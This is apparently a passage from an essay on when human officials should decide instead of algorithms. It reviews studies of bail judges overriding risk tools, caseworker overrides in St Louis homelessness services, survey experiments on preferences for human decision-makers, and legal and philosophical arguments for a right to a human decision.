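Rambachan's 2022 version gave the same figure, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes. The figure depends on how misconduct is defined and on what preferences judges are assumed to have. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted either a missed court date or a rearrest as misconduct, at least 64 percent of judges made systematic mistakes. When they let judges give separate weights to missed court dates, non-violent crime and violent crime, the minimum fell back to 20 percent.

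The judges who failed responded too little to differences in risk. Their largest mistakes all involved defendants in the two lowest or two highest risk bands. In the six middle bands, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate predictions. Some combination of preferences and private information would justify those decisions, but the predictions may still have been inaccurate.

The assumption about preferences could still be wrong in ways the records don't show. Rambachan and Ludwig give the example of family circumstances, which a judge may learn in court. Suppose single parents miss more court dates because they cannot find childcare, and a judge is reluctant to jail them because of their children. Her deliberate decisions to release these riskier defendants will look like mistakes.

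A judge who fails the test may still have useful private information, because the test detects a large enough E but doesn't rule out U. Rambachan's simulations suggest that this distinction matters for policy. Automating only the decisions at the extremes of risk, where judges made systematic mistakes, did at least as well as the judges and up to 20 percent better. Replacing the judges altogether did up to 25 percent worse under some ways of weighing detention against missed court dates. These figures are for the worst case consistent with the data, and they describe judges from before 2019, when New York changed the rules on when judges can set bail.

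### Judges who override a real algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 bail judges who were shown an algorithm's recommendations. The study covers 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as prior arrests and age at first arrest, and recommended detention in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of those recommendations and 12 percent of the recommendations to release.

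The researchers separated skill from leniency by holding each judge's release rate fixed. For a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would happen if the algorithm released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking and only wants to release more people will have the same rate of misconduct (missing court or being arrested for a new crime) as the algorithm at her release rate. Her misconduct rate will be lower if she ranks people better than the algorithm, and higher if she ranks them worse.

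The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released, then extended the line to a judge who releases everyone. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants. They repeated the calculation for groups with lower risk scores to estimate the algorithm's results at other release rates.

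About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and on average their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by picking people at random, although that figure has a standard error of 14 points. Angelova and colleagues' later abstract in the *Review of Economic Studies* repeats the 90 percent finding.

The defendants the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent, higher than the 14.7 percent for all defendants. Angelova and colleagues conclude that releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate. But the number of people who commit misconduct would rise from about 13 to about 15 of every 100 defendants, because the judges released only 83 of them.

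Fixing the release rate rules out a general preference for leniency as an explanation, but judges might still favour particular defendants or worry more about particular crimes. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. At least 74 percent did worse within every group of defendants defined by race, age, education or seriousness of charge, so preferences for broad categories of defendant explain little of the result.

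### What the better judges did

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. The estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify this minority exactly, so the researchers compared two broader groups. They called a judge high-skill if there was more than a 10 percent chance that she did at least as well as the algorithm, a generous standard. The high-skill group had a misconduct rate 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, and the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

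The high-skill and low-skill judges overrode the algorithm equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way. To see what else they were using, the researchers built models that imitated each group's decisions from those facts alone. The two models' decisions led to almost the same misconduct rates, but the high-skill judges did better than their model and the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. This suggests that both groups used information outside the algorithm, but only the high-skill judges benefited from it.

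The low-skill judges were less likely than the high-skill judges to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, which does predict misconduct. They also reacted to irrelevant events. After a different defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 points over the next four shifts, while the high-skill judges' rate barely changed.

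In a survey, the low-skill judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money. Years of experience did not predict which group a judge belonged to. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group.

The high-skill judges were also more likely to attach conditions to release, such as drug treatment or supervision. Treatment may prevent misconduct, so part of their success could come from changing what defendants did rather than predicting it. An agency could attach the same conditions while using an algorithm to choose whom to release.

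Much of the judges' private information was also already in writing. They generally decided before the hearing, using a report that included facts the algorithm did not use, such as homelessness and a detailed description of the charge. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the judge typically asked no questions. The study is therefore good evidence that some people can use extra facts well, but much weaker evidence that those facts are hard to formalise. We can also learn little from it about judges who talk to defendants at length.

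### Homelessness services in St Louis

Caseworkers may override a rule because they disagree with its aim. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who must choose which of two households gets a single place. The official rule gives the place to the household in greater need. The caseworker would rather give it to the one that would benefit more, but she can depart from the rule only a limited number of times.

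Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. At the second decision, an override is equally likely to add nothing or 10 units of welfare. Saving the override is therefore worth 5 on average, so she should use it at the first decision only if it would add more than 5. If every gain were ten times as large, saving the override would be worth 50, and she would override in the same cases.

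Pokharel and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their model, how often the caseworker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains, not on their size. If a few cases offer very large gains, she saves her overrides for them. If most gains are similar, she uses her overrides early. An agency therefore cannot tell from the number of overrides how much good they do, even when the caseworker knows exactly which household would benefit more.

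Pokharel and colleagues then looked at records from St Louis for 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers used their own judgement and had no algorithm to override. The researchers fitted a small decision tree to the placements and counted any departure from its prediction as an override.

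These overrides varied with the number of free places. When about four more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers sent a household to a shelter against the tree's prediction were 19 percent lower. When about six more households than usual had left the shelters, the odds were 16 percent higher. Overrides in the other direction, from shelter to housing, became less common after more households left the shelters. They became somewhat more common after more households left transitional housing, but this was not significant at the 5 percent level.

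The odds of an override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and lower in November and December than in October, when the federal financial year begins. The model predicts this pattern of early overrides when gains are similar, but Pokharel and colleagues warn that staffing and intake could also produce it. For example, difficult cases may wait over the weekend.

A caseworker does not learn more about a family because somebody else has moved out, so private information about households cannot fully explain when caseworkers override, though it may explain which households they choose. The caseworker does know that a place is free, which is the kind of knowledge of time and place Hayek described. But the researchers counted departures using the service's own records, so software could use that information too.

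The study also cannot show whether the overrides helped anyone, because the researchers did not observe the gains. Some overrides may not reflect private information or a different aim. The tree could use at most four recorded facts about a household, so a caseworker who considered a fifth might seem to be departing from the rule.

### Whose preference an override expresses

If an official overrides a system because her aims differ from those it was designed to serve, the next step is to find out whether the public shares her aims. She may be acting out of self-interest or on a sincere personal view about how lenient a court should be, or she may have noticed a public aim that the designers forgot.

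Self-interest is easiest to detect when the official's own stakes change but the cases do not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The judges may simply have been doing what voters wanted during the campaign and following their own views the rest of the time, in which case their ordinary overrides did not express the voters' preference.

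Recommendations can also change the consequences an official faces for a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright argues that this fits with recommendations changing the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For instance, a judge who releases someone on a tool's advice can point to that advice if the person commits a crime. If so, judges were harsher without recommendations partly because they feared blame. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) similarly describes judges under bureaucratic, legal and political pressure using risk scores to manage their own legitimacy.

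Even a sincere preference may lack public authority. When judges' release rates for similar defendants differ by 25 percentage points, the judges cannot all be carrying out the same public policy. A defendant who stays in jail because he was assigned a strict judge can reasonably ask who authorised that judge's standard. Under the law in the mid-Atlantic city, judges were to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge there who detained people because they would not admit guilt was pursuing an aim the law had ruled out.

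Officials' preferences can still be useful evidence about what the public wants. If many caseworkers independently depart from a rule in the same way, its designers may have left something out. In St Louis, the conflict may lie partly in the policy. Pokharel and colleagues note that homelessness services tell caseworkers to put the most vulnerable first, then often judge the results by how many households stay housed. A caseworker who favours households likely to benefit may only be responding to how the results are judged.

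Even a good aim must be adopted by somebody with the authority to do so, because other people lose out. Each time a caseworker gives a place to the household that will benefit more, a household in greater need goes without it. The agency could publish the aim and let people object, or the legislature could change the rule. Surveys and experiments can show how many people share the official's preference.

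If the public adopts the aim, the agency can usually change the system's objective instead of keeping the official, unless the aim requires a person, as mercy may. Agencies could learn more from overrides by asking officials to record the fact they relied on or the aim they were pursuing. The agencies could then check the facts against later outcomes and refer the aims to whoever sets the policy. However, few officials are likely to write that they were afraid of being blamed.

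## Measuring how much people value the procedure itself

A caseworker may be sure that claimants want a person to decide their claims, but her overrides cannot show whether they do. The agency could ask them, but a claimant who says she would prefer a person may say so only because she expects a person to make fewer mistakes. In the inequality K − E + V > C, her answer is then a guess about K − E and not evidence about V, and the agency can estimate K − E better from its own records.

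To measure V, researchers have to vary the procedure and its accuracy separately. If every human option in a survey is also the more accurate one, people who value the procedure and people who fear mistakes will give the same answers.

### How a conjoint experiment works

Researchers can separate principled from cost-based reasons with a *conjoint experiment*, in which people choose between options whose features the researchers set at random. For example, a job seeker might see two hiring systems. In System A, AI decides alone, wrongly rejects about 10 percent of qualified applicants and gives no explanation. In System B, a human decides using AI suggestions, the system wrongly rejects about 30 percent of qualified applicants, and applicants get an explanation.

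Somebody who picks System B may want the human or the explanation, and a single choice doesn't show which. But over thousands of choices, the systems with a human have about the same mix of error rates and explanations as the systems without one. If people choose the systems with a human more often, the human must be the reason.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran this experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each chose eight times which of two systems they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied in six features.

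| Feature | Options | Effect on the probability of choice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone; AI screens applicants and a human decides among the rest; AI suggests and a human decides | +0.257 for AI screening and +0.287 for AI suggesting, compared with AI alone |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10, 20 or 30 percent | +0.285 for a cut from 30 to 10 percent |
| Appeal (a human reviews a rejection) | Available or not | +0.156 |
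| Opt-out (a human evaluates from the start, on request) | Available or not | +0.129 |
| Meaningful explanation | Given or not | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | Available or not | +0.068 |

Each effect is the average change in the probability that someone chooses a system when that feature changes. For instance, job seekers chose systems in which AI decided alone 32 percent of the time, and systems in which a human decided after AI suggestions 60 percent of the time. The gap is about 0.28. (The figure in the table differs slightly because it also adjusts for chance differences in the other features.)

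Taking the two human options together, involving a human raised the probability of choice by 0.272. This effect is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.285 increase produced by cutting wrongful rejections from 30 to 10 percent.

### Does an appeal matter more when errors are common?

If job seekers value an appeal only because it can reverse a mistake, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. Suppose appeals reverse half of all wrongful rejections. Out of every 100 qualified applicants, appeals would reverse 5 rejections if 10 percent were wrongly rejected, and 15 if 30 percent were. But if applicants value an appeal as a sign of respect, its value to them need not rise with the error rate.

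Before examining the data, Wang and colleagues decided that a change of less than 0.05 in either direction would be negligible. They counted a feature's value as stable only if the whole 90 percent confidence interval for the change lay between −0.05 and 0.05. They required this because a noisy study can easily miss a real change, so failing to find a rise would not have shown that the value was stable.

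| Feature | Change in its effect as wrongful rejections rise from 10 to 30 percent | 90 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to 0.022 |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to 0.026 |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to 0.030 |
| Bias audit | +0.012 | −0.009 to 0.032 |
| Human involvement | −0.046 | −0.067 to −0.025 |

The appeal, the opt-out, the audit and the explanation all stayed within the bound. The appeal is the most informative case because its most obvious use is to correct wrongful rejections. An audit looks for unequal treatment of groups, so there was less reason to expect its value to follow the overall error rate.

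Human involvement fell outside the bound, in the opposite direction from the one error correction predicts. Its effect was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10 percent of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20 percent and 0.239 at 30 percent. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that people want a human less as errors rise, because the drop appears only at the highest rate and is not significant in another standard statistical model. A real drop could arise because the stated error rate describes the whole system, including any human in it. If a human decides and the system still rejects 30 percent of qualified applicants, the human is evidently not preventing those mistakes.

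Comparing the two human options is more informative. A human can see the applications AI would reject when it only makes suggestions, but not when it screens applicants first. If applicants wanted a human to catch wrongful rejections, their preference for the first arrangement should have grown as wrongful rejections became more common. They favoured it by 0.030, but that margin grew by only 0.005 between the lowest and highest error rates, which was not significant.

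These results suggest that V is positive for many applicants, but the experiment does not rule out other explanations. Applicants may doubt that appeals work well at a firm that makes many mistakes. If they expect an appeal to reverse half of wrongful rejections at an error rate of 10 percent, but only a sixth at 30 percent, it helps 5 people in every 100 either way, so its value does not rise with the error rate. They may also take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is more accurate than the survey stated. And since no system had an error rate below 10 percent, the experiment did not test the same-decisions question, which is whether a reason still holds when the human and the system always agree.

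### Why the effects are not rates of exchange

It is tempting to read 0.272 and 0.285 as a price, and conclude that applicants would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per 100 in return for a human. Wang and colleagues warn that the effects are not marginal rates of substitution, meaning the amount of one thing that a person would give up to get another. (Their own conclusion, that the cut in errors "is worth about as much as" involving a human, invites the same misreading.)

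The effects are averages over people who may want different things. If half the applicants cared only about whether a human decides and the other half only about the error rate, the two features could have equally large effects, even though nobody would trade any amount of one for the other. The averages also combine how many people want something with how strongly they want it, so they do not show what a majority prefers. Eight choices per person are too few to say much about individuals.

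The experiment also left out the drawbacks of each feature. A real appeal takes time and effort and may fail, and a human decision-maker costs the employer money. Applicants had to pick one of the two systems, even if they would have applied to neither. Wang and colleagues recruited the applicants through Prolific, an online survey platform, so they do not represent all job seekers.

### People judging decisions about others

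The job seekers imagined decisions about themselves. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) instead asked roughly 9,000 American adults to judge decisions about other people. Each respondent considered either bail or bank loans, and a third of them chose repeatedly between a human and an algorithm.

For each decision-maker, the survey gave the rate of crime by released defendants (or of default by borrowers) and the percentages of low-risk white and minority people wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Bansak and Paulson drew these figures at random from the same ranges for humans and algorithms, so neither performed better on average. Respondents still chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 points for loans.

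Much of this preference was associated with beliefs about accuracy. About 40 percent of the bail group thought that real judges were both fairer than algorithms and better at keeping crime down, and they chose the human 63 percent of the time. About 33 percent thought that algorithms were better at both, and they chose the algorithm 56 percent of the time. The rest thought that each was better at one. The overall averages imply that this last group favoured the human by roughly 5 points, and the loan figures imply about the same. So a small preference for humans seems to remain among people who do not think humans are better overall.

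Beliefs about real judges should not have mattered, because respondents could see the performance figures. Some may not have trusted the figures. But respondents reported their beliefs after making their choices, so those who liked human judges for other reasons may then have credited them with accuracy too.

On average, people would have liked an algorithm as much as an otherwise identical judge if the algorithm's crime rate had been 8 points lower. No reduction in the racial gap in wrongful detention, within the range that Bansak and Paulson tested, would have offset the preference for the judge.

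The job seekers preferred a human much more strongly than this, but the two experiments differ. In the hiring systems, the human worked with AI, while the judge replaced the algorithm entirely. Wang and colleagues also point out that people react differently when a decision is about them. An agency has reason to ask both the people its decisions are about and the wider public. A claimant knows best what a hearing is worth to her, but other people pay for it, and in bail cases they also bear the risk of crime.

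### Accuracy, speed and price

People may prefer a human decision-maker and still readily trade that preference for something else. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked 3,971 Americans to imagine one of four decisions about themselves: a bank loan, a disputed traffic ticket, a place in a clinical trial or a gift card from a coffee shop. They randomly assigned each person a human or an algorithm as the decision-maker, gave some facts about both, and offered a chance to switch.

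When price and speed were equal and the error rates were unknown, 65 percent chose the human. The share was similar when both error rates were low (60 percent) or both were high (64 percent), so not knowing the error rates cannot fully explain the preference. But when the error rates were unknown and the algorithm was faster or cheaper, 65 percent chose the algorithm.

Price had the strongest effect. In the traffic case, for example, a cheaper algorithm meant a fine of $200 instead of the judge's $300. Across all four decisions, 61 percent chose the algorithm when it was cheaper and 43 percent when it cost the same. When it was faster, 57 percent chose it, compared with 48 percent when it took the same time. When one decision-maker had a high error rate and the other a low one, at least 74 percent chose the more accurate one.

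For many respondents, the preference for a human was cost-based. About a third still chose the human when the algorithm was faster or cheaper. Some of them may hold a principled view, but others may only have wanted a bigger saving. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep increasing the saving and see who never switches. Bambauer and Risch left out criminal sentencing, where people may be less willing to give up a human decision for a faster or cheaper one.

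Respondents tended to stay with whichever decision-maker they had at the start. The odds of choosing the algorithm were 2.8 times as high for people who began with it. An agency that surveys claimants after automating may therefore find more support for the software than it would have found beforehand, even if the software's performance gives claimants no reason to favor it.

People make similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025) compared algorithms that ignore characteristics such as race with algorithms designed to reduce unequal effects on different groups. Support for the second type fell sharply as it became less accurate relative to the first.

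### Choices with something at stake

None of those choices had consequences for the person making them. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research suggesting that people rely on algorithmic advice more consistently when they make actual judgements than when they answer hypothetical questions.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) used real money to test whether people value having the power to decide, apart from what they gain by using it. Their method has three steps.

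1. A participant can keep a decision or hand it to a partner. She states the least effort the partner must put in before she would hand it over. At exactly that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over are equally attractive to her.
2. Each option amounts to a gamble over sums of money. She later puts a value on both gambles when they involve no power to decide.
3. If she values the gamble from handing over the decision more highly, she must have been giving up money to keep control.

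Suppose a participant values the gamble from keeping the decision at 100 points and the gamble from handing it over at 115. She had treated the two as equal when keeping the decision also gave her control, so control was worth 15 points to her. Most participants placed a positive value on control by this measure.

But a disability claimant does not decide her own claim, whether an examiner or a program handles it. The result applies more directly to officials, who may resist automation partly because they would lose a power they enjoy. It may also help explain why job seekers liked appeals and opt-outs, which let applicants decide something themselves.

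Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, ran an online experiment that let participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would decide how to redistribute money. Contrary to earlier findings, most preferred the algorithm.

The largest experiment with real consequences concerned job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. AI interviews led to 12 percent more job offers, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, nearly four in five applicants given the choice picked the AI, possibly because it was more convenient.

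The applicants were choosing only who would interview them, so their preference for the AI does not necessarily contradict what Wang and colleagues found. Human recruiters still evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision. In the 2026 version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel describe the AI agents as a technology for collecting information. Applicants who chose the AI still had a person answerable for the decision, but they gave up having a person listen to them during the interview. Most evidently did not much mind this, at least for a first conversation about a customer service job.

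Even real choices are an imperfect measure of what people value. The AI interviews were available sooner, and some applicants may have expected to perform better with one interviewer than the other. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes follow-up research on whether employers can learn something about applicants from their choice of interviewer. If so, applicants may choose with the employer's reaction in mind.

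People can apply for a job without approving of how the employer selects applicants. On a five-point scale, the job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study rated their intention to apply to employers using AI at 3.24 on average, but the legitimacy of such hiring at 2.85. Benefit claimants have even less choice, since they cannot take their claims to another agency. Wang and colleagues call for tests in settings where people cannot go elsewhere.

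### Preferences that may change

If people dislike automated decisions only because they are new, an agency that keeps a human to satisfy them may soon be paying for something nobody wants. Wang and colleagues found little sign that novelty explains the dislike. Three-quarters of their job seekers said that AI had evaluated them before, and human involvement had nearly the same effect on this group's choices (0.269) as on everyone else's (0.282). However, this comparison is between different people, and nobody tracked whether individuals' views changed with experience. Those with experience may also have applied for different kinds of jobs.

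Beliefs about what algorithms can do are more likely to go out of date. Sunstein and Gaffe mention a 2019 study in which people distrusted algorithms to predict how funny a joke would be, although algorithms can now do this better than humans. Bansak and Paulson ran their survey in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released. Their findings on how people weigh crime against wrongful detention may well still hold, but the share of people who expect judges to outperform algorithms could be quite different today.

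The answers also depend on what kind of human decision-maker respondents imagine. Sunstein and Gaffe report that people are more reluctant to use an algorithm when the alternative is an expert, and more willing when the alternative is someone unskilled or chosen at random. Job seekers who read that "a human decides" may have pictured a careful recruiter with time to read their application. If an agency plans to employ an official who spends two minutes on each file, it should describe that official in the survey.

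### Preferences based on a mistake about accuracy

Suppose 60 out of 100 claimants want a human examiner, but 40 of them want one only because they wrongly believe that examiners make fewer mistakes than the software. The agency has to decide whether to count all 60 preferences or only the 20 that don't depend on this false belief.

Only 20 claimants' preferences count toward the estimate of V. The other 40 are predicting K − E, which the agency has already measured. Adding their preferences to V would credit the examiner with an advantage she does not have. Sunstein and Gaffe warn that rejecting an algorithm out of ignorance or bias can do serious harm, and they recommend clearly demonstrating what the algorithm does better.

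Bambauer and Risch give people's existing preferences more weight. They argue that a policy that ignores these preferences will lack legitimacy and be harder to carry out, although regulators may still override them. If some of the 40 claimants mistakenly distrust the software so much that they never apply, they lose benefits they are entitled to. But the agency should count that loss as a bad result of automating, separate from V, and may be able to prevent it by explaining the software better.

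The agency also needs to be sure that the claimants are wrong. Software that makes fewer mistakes overall may make more in unusual cases, and a claimant with a rare illness has good reason to care about those mistakes. Claimants may also doubt the agency's figures because officials have misled people before, as an official did during the Ombudsman's investigation of Robodebt. Repeating the figures will not persuade them, but an independent test might.

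An agency could address several of these problems by running its own conjoint experiment with claimants. It could vary the waiting time as well as the error rate, describe the actual official, and include cases where the official and the software always reach the same decision. It could then ask claimants whether they believed the survey's descriptions. A claimant who believed the decisions would be identical and still wanted the official probably values the procedure itself. If she wanted the official however long the wait, her view may be principled, though a survey cannot establish whether the agency owes her a human decision.

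## Judging the claim that a human decision is owed whatever the results

Suppose disability claimants would each give up $50 for a hearing before a person, even though software would reach the same decisions, and each hearing costs $80 more than using the software. If the claimants merely prefer a hearing, the agency should switch to software, because the extra cost is more than the hearing is worth to them. If the agency owes them a hearing, this comparison does not settle whether it should switch. A right to a hearing does not weaken because hearings become more expensive or because few people care about them, and claimants who have never thought about hearings still have it.

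Rights differ in how much they rule out, though.

- An absolute right to a human decision rules out every arrangement without one.
- A narrower right rules out certain reasons for dropping the human. An agency might not be free to cancel hearings to save on staff, but be free to cancel them so that dying claimants get their money three months sooner.
- A right to a minimum guarantees some hearing, though not the best one that money could buy.
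- A right that the claimant can waive stops the agency from dropping the hearing on its own initiative, but lets her choose the software.

Anyone who argues that an agency owes people a human decision should say whether they would give it up to save the agency money, and whether they would do so to benefit claimants. Their reason is fully principled only if they would refuse in both cases.

### The balancing test in American law

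American courts mostly decide how much procedure an agency owes by weighing its benefits against its costs. The leading case came from the disability programme. LexPlug's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a summary of the case, explains that George Eldridge began receiving benefits in 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he replied that he had not improved. The question in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) was whether officials had to hold an evidentiary hearing before they stopped someone's payments. The Court held that they did not, after considering three factors:

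1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of further safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the financial and administrative burden of those safeguards.

An invented example shows the reasoning, though courts do not do the arithmetic. If a wrongful stop costs a claimant $6,000, and a hearing beforehand would lower the risk of one from 10 to 8 percent, the hearing is worth $120 per case. If the hearing costs $400, the test gives no reason to hold it. Under the same test, having a human decide has no value as a safeguard if software would make the same decisions.

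The test therefore covers K, E and C but omits V. Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) reports that the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw complained in 1976 that the Court treated accuracy as the only purpose of procedure. In 1981 Mashaw gave an account based on dignity, in which people need to explain and justify what they have done, and an institution that doesn't let them do so denies their self-worth. On this account, a claimant loses something if nobody hears her, even when the decision is right.

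But if the loss is in how she feels, a court could add it to the test as a fourth factor and still find that preventing it costs too much. Mashaw's account supports a right only if refusing to hear her wrongs her whether or not she minds.

### A right that leaves room for cost

In *A Matter of Principle*, Dworkin (1985) defends procedural rights of this stronger sort. He starts by asking whether innocent people, if they have a right not to be convicted, also have a right to the most accurate trial possible. Juries of 25 might make slightly fewer mistakes than juries of 12, but they would cost much more. No country provides the most accurate trials it could, and few people think this makes every trial unjust.

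At the other extreme, Dworkin imagines a "cost-efficient society" that never knowingly convicts an innocent person but chooses its trial procedures by weighing the suffering that mistaken convictions cause against the benefits of cheaper trials. Dworkin finds this inconsistent. Any punishment causes *bare harm*, such as pain or lost liberty. An unjust punishment also causes *moral harm*, the injustice itself, which occurs even if nobody discovers it. When a community wrongly executes a sick old man for treason, the bare harm may be small but the moral harm is great. A society that refuses to frame innocent people whatever the benefit must believe in moral harm, so it cannot consistently ignore moral harm when it designs its trials.

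Dworkin concludes that people have a right to procedures that give the risk of moral harm its proper weight, and a right to have that risk weighed consistently with the rest of the community's law. Both rights override ordinary cost-benefit calculations, but they guarantee only minimum protection. He extends them from criminal trials to civil cases.

If Dworkin's principles also apply to benefits, an agency whose system often wrongly accuses people of fraud has to show that it treats this injustice as seriously as the law does elsewhere. Showing that the savings outweigh the distress is not enough. Dworkin thinks a majority may fairly choose how much risk to run if everyone is about equally exposed, but that the choice is less fair if the risk falls on a distinct group. Most voters will never face a benefit fraud investigation, so by this reasoning their decision to economise on such investigations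 deserves extra scrutiny.

These rights are principled, but they concern the risk of a wrong result. Software that made the same decisions as a judge would satisfy them equally well. Dworkin adds that framing someone is worse than convicting him by mistake, partly because the lie insults his dignity, so the same punishment can wrong one person more than another. A defender of human decisions must still argue that leaving a correct decision to a machine also insults a person's dignity.

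### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), supplies such an argument. It has five steps.

1. Some decisions have very high stakes and belong to a relationship that already carries duties, such as a judge's to a defendant or a doctor's to a patient.
2. The decision-maker in such a relationship owes the other person *recognition respect*, a term from the philosopher Stephen Darwall for the respect that all people deserve simply as human moral agents.
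3. Recognition respect requires somebody to bear the moral weight of the decision, which means endorsing it for this particular person while understanding what it will do to their life.
4. A machine cannot do this, because it lacks self-consciousness and emotion and does not share human vulnerability.
5. So when a machine decides, the person misses something they are owed, even if human experts would have decided the same way.

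Even if a future machine could bear moral weight, Susienka questions whether people should hand over duties that they owe to one another.

The conclusion would hold even if the algorithm made the same decisions as a human, so the argument is value-based. But Susienka accepts that a society might reasonably decide that using AI is its best option, all things considered, and wants public deliberation to settle which decisions should carry a right to a human. The argument therefore supports the claim that something valuable is lost, but does not establish how much that loss should count.

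Susienka also describes a loss to the people who hand over their decisions. Judges who must apply a law to a particular defendant have to keep asking whether the law is good, and citizens who leave such matters to machines may stop feeling responsible for their society. Much of this is a prediction about results, since it implies that laws would get worse and democracy would weaken over time.

Another argument, from Susienka, is that people deserve a judgment about their own case instead of a report about people like them, and Susienka objects to judging a person by their zip code. A system with detailed records of the individual would meet much of this objection. Susienka supports the objection by claiming that probabilities give no information about an individual case, which is too strong. If a patient learns that an operation kills one in ten people with her condition, that matters to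 her own choice.

### A clerk, a distant judge and a willing defendant

Suppose a clerk looks up a claimant's age, education and past work in a table, then writes down the award it lists. If the clerk may not depart from the table, nobody in the office has judged whether the award is right for this claimant. According to the third step of Susienka's argument, the claimant already lacks recognition, so she loses nothing more when a program replaces the clerk.

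One could reply that the legislature took moral responsibility when it approved the table, but it could approve a program in the same way. Susienka also thinks responsibility fails when a community spreads it so thinly that no one feels it. The argument therefore supports keeping officials who have discretion, and it is as much a reason to change the clerk's job as to resist the software.

The second case is a judge who never meets the defendant. Appeal judges often work from a written record, and the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied generally decided before the hearing. If recognition requires a meeting, many ordinary court decisions lack it. If recognition doesn't require a meeting, it depends on what goes on in the judge's mind while she reads. Two judges might spend an hour on the same file and pass the same sentence, one troubled by it and the other bored. On this second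 view, only the bored judge would have wronged the defendant, and the defendant could never find out.

That result is strange but not absurd, since Dworkin's moral harm can also go unnoticed. It does limit what a law can achieve, because nobody can order a judge to be troubled. A legal right to a human decision can therefore give the defendant, at best, a good chance of recognition. A legislature can improve that chance by giving judges enough time and the power to decide otherwise, and by requiring them to sign their decisions and explain them to the defendant.

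A defendant from a group that judges have long treated unfairly might prefer to have software decide his case. Susienka would let him choose that. This makes sense if the right to a human decision is his to waive, like the right to a lawyer. But he cannot accept the loss to judges and citizens on their behalf, so someone who gave that loss great weight would have to refuse some defendants' requests for a software decision.

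The defendant may also doubt that a human would show him any respect. Huq points out that in a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may quickly go over a person's failings and come to dislike that person, and that an impersonal system may protect the person's dignity better. Susienka could answer that a contemptuous official fails to give recognition, which software cannot give at all. That is true, but it does not help a claimant who has to choose between that official and the software, because she would get recognition from neither.

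### Huq's four candidate justifications

Huq considers whether people should have a general right to a human decision. Because people design and train every system, Huq argues that such a right is meaningful only if it brings in a human after a system has classified someone. Huq limits the discussion to predictions for which plenty of past data exist, as in welfare, hiring and bail, and accepts that machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element. Huq and Susienka therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest.

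| Justification | Huq's reply | Does it rest on knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are more accurate | Algorithms usually make fewer mistakes in predictions | Yes, unless humans are only better at using the same facts |
| People have an interest in taking part and giving their reasons | Taking part for its own sake may be little more than an aesthetic preference, and human reviewers often add mistakes | Taking part does not, but supplying new facts does |
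| The state owes people reasoned, individual decisions | Officials give no reasons for many decisions, and a system can use individual evidence | The demand for reasons does not, but the demand for individual evidence largely does |
| Human decisions benefit society, for example by slowing the use of state power or letting the law develop | Audits and other institutions are better suited to this than individual rights | Mostly not, since it concerns wider effects |

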